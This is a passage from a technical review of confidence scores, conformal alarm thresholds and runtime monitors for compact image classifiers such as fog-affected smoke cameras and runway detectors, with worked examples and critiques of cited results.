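The first step also needs changing for a very small network, because Shin and Kim's rule keeps at least 128 numbers after the removal, and some compact classifiers start with fewer. A designer could probably skip the step, since the combined score on the five main networks hardly changed with the number of directions removed, even when none were removed.

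### What fits on a device

The softmax and energy scores need only a few operations on numbers the network has already computed. Distances to neighbours need more memory because the device must store the features of training images. Storing 768 32-bit numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 3.9 GB. CANARY stores 256 numbers for each correctly classified image, and Shin and Kim report a total of about 0.6 GB, which suggests 16 bits per number. That might fit on a Raspberry Pi, but it is hundreds of times the flash memory of a typical microcontroller.

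A hazard classifier with two classes may need far less storage. With 1,000 stored images per class, 256 numbers per image and one byte per number, the collection takes 512 KB. Together with the 325 KB person detector described earlier, it would just fit in 1 MB of flash, leaving little room for other software. Shin and Kim did not test collections this small or rounding to one byte. The Mahalanobis distance does not require stored images. For 256 features, its table of how they vary together takes about 132 KB at four bytes per number, because half of the table mirrors the other half and need not be stored.

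Other methods avoid stored training data by examining many images at once. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, consider it infeasible to keep a large training set on edge devices. Their monitor draws several plausible versions of the network's last layer and counts how often their predictions differ from the network's usual predictions. It raises a warning if disagreement on a batch of new images is unusually high compared with familiar batches. This can show that a camera's predictions have become unreliable, but not whether to accept the prediction for a single image.

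The hardware can also change the confidence score. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) notes that methods based on confidence usually assume a stable digital signal, which noisy analog chips do not provide. On these chips, the same picture might reach the threshold once and fall below it the next time. Choosing the threshold therefore requires scores from the finished device, as does testing in fog.

### QUTE and its successors

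Ghanathe and Wilton based QUTE, their method for microcontrollers, on the observation that small networks can lose more confidence than large ones on corrupted images. In fog, average confidence fell by 30% in their smallest test network and by 11% in their largest. With random noise, it fell less in the smallest network (7%) than in the largest (13%).

An early exit is a small classifier attached partway through a network, so it behaves like the output of a shallower network. Averaging several exits can give better confidence scores, but the exits take up a lot of memory. QUTE uses them only during training. It adds several light output blocks at the end of the network and, before each batch of training images, copies weights from one early exit into each block. After training, the engineers delete the early exits and the original output block. The device averages the probabilities from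 the $K$ remaining blocks:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x)$$

The confidence score is the highest average probability. On a chip with 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of RAM, the plain CIFAR-10 classifier used 187.5 KB and took 291 milliseconds per image. QUTE used 201 KB and took 298 milliseconds, about 7% more memory and 2% more time. An ensemble of two separate networks exceeded the available memory by 1.9 KB.

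The next table again gives the percentage of pairs in the right order. The first two rows compare correct and incorrect answers on a mix of clean and corrupted images. The last two compare correct answers on familiar images with answers on objects from unknown classes.

| Test | Plain network | Separate networks | QUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, clean and corrupted | 75 | 85 | 87 |
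| CIFAR-10, clean and corrupted | 84 | 86 | 86 |
| Digits against clothing | 7 | 78 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 88 | 92 | 91 |

When a picture of clothing was paired with a digit that the plain digit network had read correctly, the network was more confident about the clothing in 93% of pairs. A confidence threshold would therefore have rejected the digits first. QUTE corrected most of this problem, but on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the task a camera would perform, it scored only two or three points higher than the plain network.

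Temperature scaling, which corrects confidence on ordinary images, was not enough for foggy ones. On foggy digits, a version of QUTE that used temperature scaling instead of the copied weights had a median confidence of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for QUTE itself.

Ghanathe and Wilton also used the average confidence over the last 100 images to detect a fall in accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, QUTE's detection score rose from 0.30 for the mildest corruption to 0.78 for the most severe, where 1 is perfect. It would therefore detect mild degradation poorly. A smoke camera that takes one picture a minute would also need 100 minutes to collect that many images. None of the tests involved rare hazards.

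Two successors from 2025 come from one research group. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, attach small predictors at two points in the network. Each predicts the output of a layer from the output of the one before it, including how much that output normally varies. A large error suggests that the image is passing through the network in an unusual way, even if the final confidence is high. At each point the score is

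$$e = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $a_i$ are the layer's $d$ actual outputs, $\mu_i$ the predicted values and $\sigma_i$ their normal spread.

On the four tests in the table, Lamaakal and colleagues report 90%, 87%, 86% and 94%, all slightly better than QUTE. But their figures for every competing method are identical to Ghanathe and Wilton's, even though their digit network is 99% accurate on clean images and Ghanathe and Wilton's is about 91% accurate. They probably copied those figures. If so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new score.

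The memory figures raise a similar doubt. On the smaller chip, the CIFAR-10 program takes 158 KB with the added predictors and 180 KB without them. Adding parts cannot by itself shrink a program, so the two versions must differ in other ways. By the researchers' formula, a predictor takes about 8 KB at the small end of their suggested range. At the large end it takes 132 KB, which is more than half of the chip's flash.

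The group's other method, described in *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025), compares the latest probabilities, features and label with those from a short history, 16 frames for images. Sudden changes raise the uncertainty. The device abstains when the uncertainty is high compared with earlier values, within a limit on how often it may abstain.

Both parts of this design could fail on a fixed camera in lasting fog. Successive foggy pictures look alike, so a wrong answer that stays the same may appear reliable, and a frozen picture would look even more consistent. The threshold also moves with the recent images, so fog may begin to count as normal, as it can when a device adapts its network. With a limit of 5%, a camera that takes 1,440 pictures a day could abstain on only about 72 of them in the long run, even if fog hid the hillside all day.

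*Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) still lists confidence calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among its open research directions.

### When abstaining prevents a miss

No score can reject an error when the image looks like one the classifier typically gets right. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a mistake when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. If the training set contains many images of harmless foggy hillsides, a foggy hillside with a hidden fire may look like an ordinary "no smoke" picture.

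Abstention also prevents a miss only if a person or another system then finds the hazard. In the earlier example, the classifier misses 55 of 100 hazards in fog. Suppose 40 of those misses and 10 of the 45 correct alarms score below the abstention threshold. If the software treats an abstention as "no alarm", 65 hazards go unreported, 10 more than before. If a ranger checks every abstention and recognises all the hazards, only the 15 high-confidence misses remain. In thick fog, however, the ranger may not be able to recognise the hazards in the picture either.

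## Setting an alarm threshold that bounds the miss rate

If nobody can check the images on which a device abstains, the designer has to limit misses through the alarm threshold. Developers often leave it at a common value such as 0.25 or 0.5, but two networks can have very different miss rates at the same threshold. When Sandireddy set it to 0.5 on the D-Fire test images, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. At 0.25 they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. A developer who replaced YOLOv5s with YOLOv8n and kept the threshold at 0.5 could double the number of missed fires without knowing it.

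A safer method sets the threshold from the scores of labelled hazard images held out of training. This keeps the expected miss rate at or below a chosen target, provided that new hazard images are of the same kind as the held-out ones, which is usually not the case in fog.

### Choosing a threshold by rank

The method is a form of split conformal prediction, a technique that turns the scores of any trained model into decisions with a known error rate. Suppose engineers have $n$ held-out hazard images and want a miss rate of at most $\alpha$. They run the finished network on these images, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set

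$$t = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score and the brackets mean rounding down. The device raises an alarm on every image that scores $t$ or more. If $k$ comes out as zero, it has to raise an alarm on every image.

With 99 held-out hazard images and a target miss rate of 5%, $k = \lfloor 0.05 \times 100 \rfloor = 5$, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new hazard image is of the same kind as these, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. The device misses it only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it among the lowest five, so the probability of a miss is 5%. With $n$ held-out images, the probability is $k/(n+1)$, which cannot exceed the target $\alpha$ because $k$ was rounded down. Tied scores can only reduce it, since a score equal to the threshold sets off the alarm.

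This argument assumes that the $n+1$ images are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Random draws from one large collection satisfy this assumption. The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the network. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the result is then useless. To meet a 5% miss-rate target, an alarm with random scores would have to go off on about 95% of all images, including harmless ones.

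A 1% target needs at least 99 hazard images. With 99, $k$ is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score. With 98, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 0.99, which rounds down to $k = 0$. In general, a target of $\alpha$ needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ hazard images, which is 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a quadcopter warning system based on 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate it could enforce was 1/26, or 3.8%.

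This shortage of hazard examples also limits cleverer rules. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit for rules that use only the order of the scores. With $n$ hazard examples, such a rule cannot both guarantee a miss rate of $\alpha$ for every distribution of scores and keep the false alarm rate below $1 - (n+1)\alpha$. With 49 images and a 1% target, at least half of all harmless images would set off the alarm, however good the network is.

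### An average guarantee and a stricter one

The 5% in the example is an average over all the sets of 99 images that the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. If its images happen to be easy, the threshold will be too high, and the true miss rate will exceed 5% for as long as the device uses that threshold. The chance of this is about 44% if the images are independent and no scores are tied. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) chose thresholds on 1,000 artificial datasets so that the observed error was at most 5%, and only about half of the thresholds had a true error below 5%.

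Their remedy is to choose a lower rank, so that the chance of exceeding the target is at most a small number $\delta$. For an alarm, $k$ is the largest rank for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \leq \delta$$

The left side is the probability that fewer than $k$ of the held-out images come from the hardest fraction $\alpha$ of all hazard images, in which case the threshold is too high. With 99 images and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the largest permitted rank $k$ is 2. The threshold therefore drops from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest, which increases false alarms.

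This stricter version needs at least 59 hazard images for a 5% target and 299 for 1%. Luo and colleagues use a cruder formula to estimate that it needs about 600 images at 5%, which overstates how many images the average guarantee saves.

Both versions bound the share of missed images, which may differ from the share of missed fires. A 5% miss rate could mean that the device misses one frame in 20 of every fire, which hardly matters, or that it misses every frame of one fire in 20. The second is plausible with a fixed camera, because successive frames of a faint plume look alike. Engineers can bound missed fires by applying the same rule to whole fires, for instance by giving each recorded fire the highest score from its first ten minutes. A 1% target would then need recordings of at least 99 fires.

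### Two compact detectors on D-Fire

Sandireddy tested the average version on the two public detectors. He split the test images at random into halves with the same mix of categories, chose the threshold from the hazard images in one half, counted errors in the other, and repeated this 200 times. For targets of 10%, 5% and 1%, the mean miss rate was at or just below the target with both detectors and all three ways of scoring an image. Miss rates on individual splits varied by about one percentage point.

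For a 5% target miss rate under the maximum rule, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s, so a threshold of 0.5 is too high for both. The table gives the false alarm rate, in per cent, at each target.

| Detector and rule | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, maximum | 1.3 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| YOLOv8n, noisy-OR | 1.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| YOLOv8n, small boxes ignored | 1.5 | 3.0 | 19.1 |
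| YOLOv5s, maximum | 0.8 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| YOLOv5s, noisy-OR | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| YOLOv5s, small boxes ignored | 0.8 | 1.9 | 21.9 |

Lowering the limit on the miss rate from 10% to 5% adds about one false alarm per 100 harmless images. Lowering it to 1% adds between 5 and 20 more, because the threshold then has to catch the hardest hazards. These include the images on which YOLOv8n drew no box, such as one of a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset. Another shows a white plume from a power station's cooling towers, which D-Fire labels as smoke, so some of the extra false alarms result from doubtful labels. Ignoring small boxes worsens this trade-off because a small box is often the only evidence of a distant fire.

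Splitting one dataset at random makes the halves exchangeable. The experiment therefore confirms that the method works as the mathematics predicts and shows how many false alarms it produces, but it doesn't test the threshold on a new camera.

Even within D-Fire, the 5% bound on the miss rate applies only to all hazard images taken together. Under the maximum rule, both detectors found more than 99% of the images that show both fire and smoke and at least 95% of those with fire alone, but only 91.8% (YOLOv8n) and 91.4% (YOLOv5s) of those with smoke alone. Smoke-only images make up half of D-Fire's hazard images (Joshi, William and Joshi, 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection*). On a lookout tower, nearly all hazard images could show smoke alone early in a fire, when an alarm is most useful. The miss rate would then be above 8%, even with the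 same detector, threshold and weather.

Better confidence scores don't remove the need to choose a threshold. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the confidence of each box according to its colour, edges and texture. For YOLOv8n, they report that recall rose from 0.674 to 0.82 and precision from 0.712 to 0.845. These figures need some caution, because they give a mean average precision of 0.651, while their values for smoke and fire, 0.78 and 0.60, average 0.69. They also kept the threshold at 0.5, although adjusting the scores changes how many hazards fall below it. Training a fire classifier for a lower calibration error, as Zhang, Zhou and Gong (2025) do in *Learning to Calibrate for Reliable Visual Fire Detection*, doesn't guarantee a particular miss rate either.

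### False alarms per day

If each camera takes one picture a minute, YOLOv8n's false alarm rate of 2.3% means about 33 false alarms a day per camera, or about 1,260 across PyroNear's 38 cameras. Lowering the target miss rate to 1% raises the figure to about 132 a day per camera, which is more than most operators would check carefully.

The real number depends heavily on the camera's view. Many of D-Fire's harmless images show things that resemble fire or smoke, so a camera facing an empty slope may raise fewer false alarms. The highest-scoring false alarms included the foggy forest, clouds over mountains and a warm lamp on a bedroom wall. YOLOv5s also reacted to street lights, and Zhang and colleagues add red maples, headlights and water vapour. Such objects stay in view, so false alarms are likely to come in runs. A bank of cloud that sits on a ridge for three hours could set off 180 alarms.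 Some of the apparent false alarms on hillside cameras may be unlabelled distant smoke.

The conformal guarantee puts no limit on false alarms. Engineers have to measure them separately, on harmless pictures from the site.

### How fog breaks the guarantee

Suppose the engineers used clear-day images to choose a threshold for a 5% miss rate, and fog then removes every detection from a quarter of the hazard images. Those images score zero, so any threshold above zero misses them. If the device still misses 5% of the other hazard images, its total miss rate is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.05$, or about 29%. Lowering the threshold can catch more of the other hazard images, but only a threshold of zero catches the ones that score zero, and it sets off the alarm for every image.

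Adding foggy images to the held-out set exposes the problem but doesn't repair the detector. With a quarter of the held-out scores at zero, the score at rank $k$ is also zero for any target miss rate below 25%. The engineers then know before installation that the detector cannot meet the target in fog.

There is a known limit on how much protection a shift can remove. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the scores of the held-out and the new hazard images, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of scores. It is 0 if the scores are distributed alike and 1 if they never overlap. For independent images, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show that the miss rate can exceed the target by at most

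$$2d - d^2$$

In the fog example $d$ is 0.25, assuming that clear images never score zero, so the limit is 5% plus 43.75%, or about 49%. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit if all the held-out images come from one source. At any fixed threshold, the shares of missed images in the two groups can differ by at most $d$, so the miss rate is at most 30%, close to the 29% calculated above. The looser limit, however, also covers held-out images collected while conditions were changing.

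The distance $d$ is measured between scores, so it can stay small even when thin fog changes every pixel of an image. To measure $d$, engineers need scores from hazard images in the new conditions, and with enough of those they could choose a new threshold directly. The limit is more useful for planning. If an operator expects up to 2% of hazards to occur in untested conditions, a threshold set for a 5% miss rate only keeps the overall miss rate to 7% or less.

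### Separate thresholds for separate conditions

The most direct remedy is to sort the held-out hazard images by condition and choose a threshold for each group, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The guarantee then holds within each group, but for a target miss rate of 1%, clear air, fog and darkness each need at least 99 hazard images.

The device must also detect which condition it is in. It can use a visibility sensor or the camera's exposure time, with some errors near the boundary between conditions. It cannot determine beforehand whether a fire will show flames or only smoke, so for D-Fire's categories a designer would have to use the lowest of the thresholds for all images. This would bring every category within the target miss rate but would cause more false alarms.

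If conditions change permanently, engineers can collect new images and start again. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because their driving experiments mostly used only about 50 unsafe examples. Fifty images of real fires in fog are much harder to collect, and 50 images of one fire taken a minute apart provide far less information than 50 independent ones.

### Reweighting and safety margins

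Reweighting helps when the held-out set contains the right conditions in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each held-out image by how common such images are in service relative to the held-out set, then sets the threshold using sums of these weights instead of a count of images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups whose frequencies change.

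Suppose an alarm threshold is set using 90 clear and 10 foggy hazard images, for a site where half of all hazards occur in fog. Each foggy image gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each clear one $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. The weights add up to 100, so a single foggy image carries 5% of the total. With a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold cannot be higher than the lowest score among the ten foggy images, so one unusual image may determine it.

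The method fails if the held-out set contains no fog, since no weight can make up for missing images. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this as a formal condition that anything that can occur in service must also be possible in the held-out data. Where conditions don't fall into clear groups, the weights must be estimated from the images themselves, and the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

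High-probability guarantees are also possible with weights, but large weights increase the number of held-out images needed. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of input becomes 21 times as common while everything else stays almost the same. For bounds that scale with the largest weight, this makes the held-out set effectively 21 times smaller, so 2,100 images count as 100.

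Another approach is to assume a maximum size of shift and lower the threshold to allow for it. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this on pictures from wildlife cameras at new positions, using a system that returns a set of possible species instead of one answer. With suitable margins, the set included the right species 90% of the time but held about seven of the 182 classes. Larger margins made the sets larger than necessary. In a fire alarm, the same caution would cause more false alarms.

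### Thresholds that learn from feedback

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, assumes nothing about how conditions change. It adjusts the target after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

For an alarm, $t$ counts hazard images, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a detection, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The device uses $\alpha_t$ instead of $\alpha$ to choose its threshold. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, and 19 detections bring it back up. Eleven misses in a row from the start push $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the device then raises an alarm on every image.

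Over $T$ hazard images, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With these settings, that is $191/T$, so a guarantee to within one percentage point requires 19,100 hazard images. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a device could miss most hazards during a foggy week and still meet it by missing almost none in the clear weeks that follow.

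The greater difficulty is that the method needs feedback on the device's misses. Gibbs and Candès tested it on share prices, where the true value is known a day later. More recent versions, in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) and *When World Models Lie* (2026), also update only after observing the outcome. A smoke camera gets no such feedback when it misses a plume. If a ranger reports the fire hours later, someone can label the frames, but the threshold stays the same until then.

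Vehicles suit this method better, because another sensor may soon confirm an obstacle. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used it to predict race car collisions. They warn that the method on its own makes predictions more cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which reduces missed collisions but increases false alarms. To reduce the false alarms, they added predictors trained on the new conditions. Their monitor also assumes that the positions of the car and the obstacles are known without error, which a camera cannot provide in fog.

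## Runtime monitors that reject inputs or predictions

An alarm threshold set on clear days may fail in fog without anyone noticing. A runtime monitor, a separate check that accepts or rejects each image or prediction, can give a warning. The next section covers what the system should do after a rejection.

### What each kind of monitor can detect

Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds by the information they use.

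An operating-conditions monitor checks readings from sensors other than the camera against the operational design domain (ODD). On a lookout tower, it could reject pictures taken after sunset or when a visibility sensor reads less than 2 km. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them one at a time. It cannot detect anything its sensors don't measure, such as a spider's web on the lens, and it doesn't catch any errors the network makes in permitted conditions.

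An input monitor compares the image with the training images before the network runs. It can detect fog, darkness or noise if these change the properties it measures. Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect. A fallen tree, for example, barely alters the brightness of a road scene. The monitor also doesn't measure how the network responds to the image, so it rejects fog that the network handles correctly as readily as fog that causes misses.

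A model monitor, which Dario and colleagues call an out-of-model-scope monitor, examines the network's internal features or its output. The confidence and distance scores described earlier are examples. A model monitor can catch an error on an ordinary-looking image, but it relies on the network it is checking, so whatever disturbs the network may disturb the monitor too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a model monitor that discards a prediction when the network's internal features lack the meaningful content its answers normally depend on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

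Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD, and a satellite receiver could show that the car is in the wrong country. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in too few training pictures, so an input monitor might flag it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up its training. If pictures of that sign look like the rest of the training set, only a model monitor has a chance of catching the error.

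### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues judge all monitors by the same three measures. Let $f(x_i)$ be the network's answer for image $x_i$, $y_i$ the correct answer, and $m(x_i)$ the monitor's decision, which is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance. For $n$ images,

$$SG = \frac{|\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=1\}|}{n}$$

$$RH = \frac{|\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=0\}|}{n}$$

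$$AC = \frac{|\{i : f(x_i) = y_i,\ m(x_i)=1\}|}{n}$$

The safety gain (SG) is the share of images on which the monitor rejects a wrong prediction. The residual hazard (RH) is the share on which it accepts a wrong prediction, and the availability cost (AC) is the share on which it rejects a correct prediction. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate without a monitor.

All three measures can mislead because they are shares of all images. If a network is right on only 18% of images, a monitor that rejects everything has an availability cost of only 0.18. Residual hazard, like accuracy, can look good even when a system misses many hazards. If 5% of images show a hazard, a residual hazard of 0.05 could mean that the system misses every one.

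### Monitoring a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on pictures of runways seen from a landing aircraft. The network, YOLOv5-n, is a small object detector that draws a box around the runway. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures, each containing one of 79 other runways.

A picture counts as an error if the detector misses the runway, draws a false box, or draws a box whose overlap with the true outline is less than 70% of the area the two cover together. By this strict standard, 20.2% of the pictures count as errors. An alarm that only had to report whether a runway was present would probably make fewer errors. The researchers also report that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. That would imply errors on at least 21.9% of the pictures, so the two figures probably come from slightly different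 settings.

The operating-conditions monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply in flight. It accepts a picture only if the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but this monitor cannot check those conditions because the pictures have no weather data.

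The input monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The researchers derived a normal range for each measure from the training pictures, leaving out a small share of extreme values, such as 1%. The monitor rejects a picture if any measure falls outside its range.

The model monitor uses box abstraction. This method records the numbers in the network's last layer for every correct detection in the training pictures, groups them into clusters, and draws the smallest possible box around each cluster. If each detection had only two numbers, a cluster whose first number ranged from 1 to 3 and whose second ranged from 4 to 6 would give a rectangle. A new detection at (2, 5) would lie inside it, but one at (2, 7) would lie outside, and the monitor would reject the second unless another rectangle contained it.

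The table shows the results in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show what share of the network's errors and what share of its correct answers each monitor rejected.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23 | 20 |
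| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20 | 19 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20 | 8 |
| Conditions and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 37 | 25 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48 | 39 |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, but they rejected 40.8% of all pictures, most of which the network had classified correctly. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures they accepted, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The improvement was small mainly because, on these pictures, the operating-conditions and input monitors rejected correct answers almost as often as errors. The model monitor was more selective.

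Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected pictures at random, at the rates in the table, would together catch 51% of the errors, compared with the 48% that the real monitors caught. The researchers acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

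### Severe fog and severe noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added simulated fog, noise, blur and brightness changes to the same test pictures. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The next table gives the fog results as percentages of all pictures.

| Fog | Pictures with an error | Rejected by input monitor | Rejected by model monitor |
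|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24.2 | 40.0 | 12.6 |
| Medium | 26.1 | 78.6 | 14.3 |
| Severe | 29.3 | 94.7 | 17.0 |

In severe fog, the input monitor rejects 94.7% of all pictures, including 94% of those the network classified correctly. This cuts the residual hazard from 0.293 to 0.012, but rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have cut it to 0.016. The monitor is therefore detecting fog, and it barely distinguishes the foggy pictures the network gets wrong from those it gets right. As the fog thickened from light to severe, the monitor's rejections more than doubled, while the network's error rate rose by only five percentage points.

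The model monitor left a residual hazard of 0.213 in severe fog. It rejected 27% of the errors and 13% of the correct answers, so it was more selective but missed most of the errors.

Under the most severe noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of the pictures. The input monitor rejected every picture. The model monitor rejected 46% of the few correct answers but only 6% of the errors, which is far worse than random rejection, probably because it examines only the boxes the network draws. If noise hides the runway and the network draws no box, this monitor has nothing to check. A hazard alarm that monitored only its detections would likewise fail to flag the fires and people it missed.

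The input monitor also misses some distortions that cause errors. Under medium "frosted blur", the network made errors on 39% of the pictures, but the input monitor accepted 81% of them. This kind of blur probably changes the four statistics too little for the monitor to detect.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The results in fog illustrate a point from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, in which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor exists to stop wrong answers and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for this. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones, because networks get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong.

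It is also unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These figures don't determine the factor at which a picture becomes out-of-distribution (OOD).

Suppose a tester counts pictures brightened by a factor of 2 as unfamiliar, and a monitor perfectly separates 1,000 of them from 1,000 originals. It rejects all the brightened pictures, which catches 196 errors but discards 804 correct answers. It accepts all the originals, including 63 errors, so even with perfect sorting it lets through 24% of the network's errors.

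Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test with two network designs, three image datasets and nine sets of unfamiliar images for each dataset. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When those images showed objects from unknown classes, so that every answer about them was wrong, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It missed more errors under covariate shifts such as blur, where it also rejected many correct answers.

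The share of missed errors could be much larger in deployment, where unfamiliar objects are rare. If a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images and 1% of all images show an unfamiliar object, a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would catch about 14% of the errors.

The same experiments compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on whether the researchers scored them on catching unfamiliar images or on catching errors. Someone choosing a monitor should therefore test it on the errors of the network it will check. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, however familiar the image is. Guérin and colleagues also recommend fitting a monitor only on training images that the network classifies correctly, since misclassified images are not examples of safe behaviour. In their test of box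 abstraction, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues followed this advice for their runway monitor.

The main reply is that caution is appropriate where nobody has measured the network's error rate. Dario and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the original argument, accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. If severe fog occurs 1% of the time, rejecting 94.7% of foggy images removes about 1% of all images. In addition, the network's 71% success rate in severe fog comes from simulated, labelled images, and an operator in real fog has no such figure.

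This reply is convincing for a site where fog is rare and something else can take over. It is less convincing for a hillside that is foggy 20% of the time, where the monitor would reject about 19% of the camera's pictures, often for hours at a time. It also doesn't justify the input monitor's rejections in the first runway experiment, which discarded 19% of the correct answers on uncorrupted pictures.

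### Light fog

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) tested whether fog that is too thin to detect also does little harm. They used two networks, P2F and U3HS, which assign a class to every pixel of a street scene and are much larger than a compact classifier. They added simulated fog at three densities and measured how unusual each picture's internal features were compared with those of the clear training pictures.

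The second column of the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the foggy picture looked more unusual than the clear one. Guessing would give 50%. The other columns give the percentage overlap between the predicted regions and the true ones.

| Fog ($\beta$ per metre) | Fog detected | Overlap, P2F | Overlap, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
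| 0.02 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The networks perform best in the lightest fog, which is hard to detect, and worst in the densest, which is easy to detect. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that missing light fog is less critical, which is reasonable when the task is labelling roads and buildings.

Their own test with small obstacles on the road gave less reassuring results. In clear air, U3HS flagged 26% of the ordinary pixels when set to find 95% of the obstacle pixels. In the lightest fog, that figure rose to 45%, while the fog detector ordered only 60.5% of pairs correctly. P2F was unaffected, so the harm depends on the network as well as the fog.

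Distance matters even more for a smoke camera. In the earlier example, fog with $\beta = 0.001$ left only 14% of the contrast of a plume 2 km away. That density is a fifth of the lightest in this test, so fog that hides a distant fire may be too thin for such a monitor to detect. A visibility sensor or a check on whether a distant ridge is still visible would be a better way to detect it.

### Monitors that predict errors

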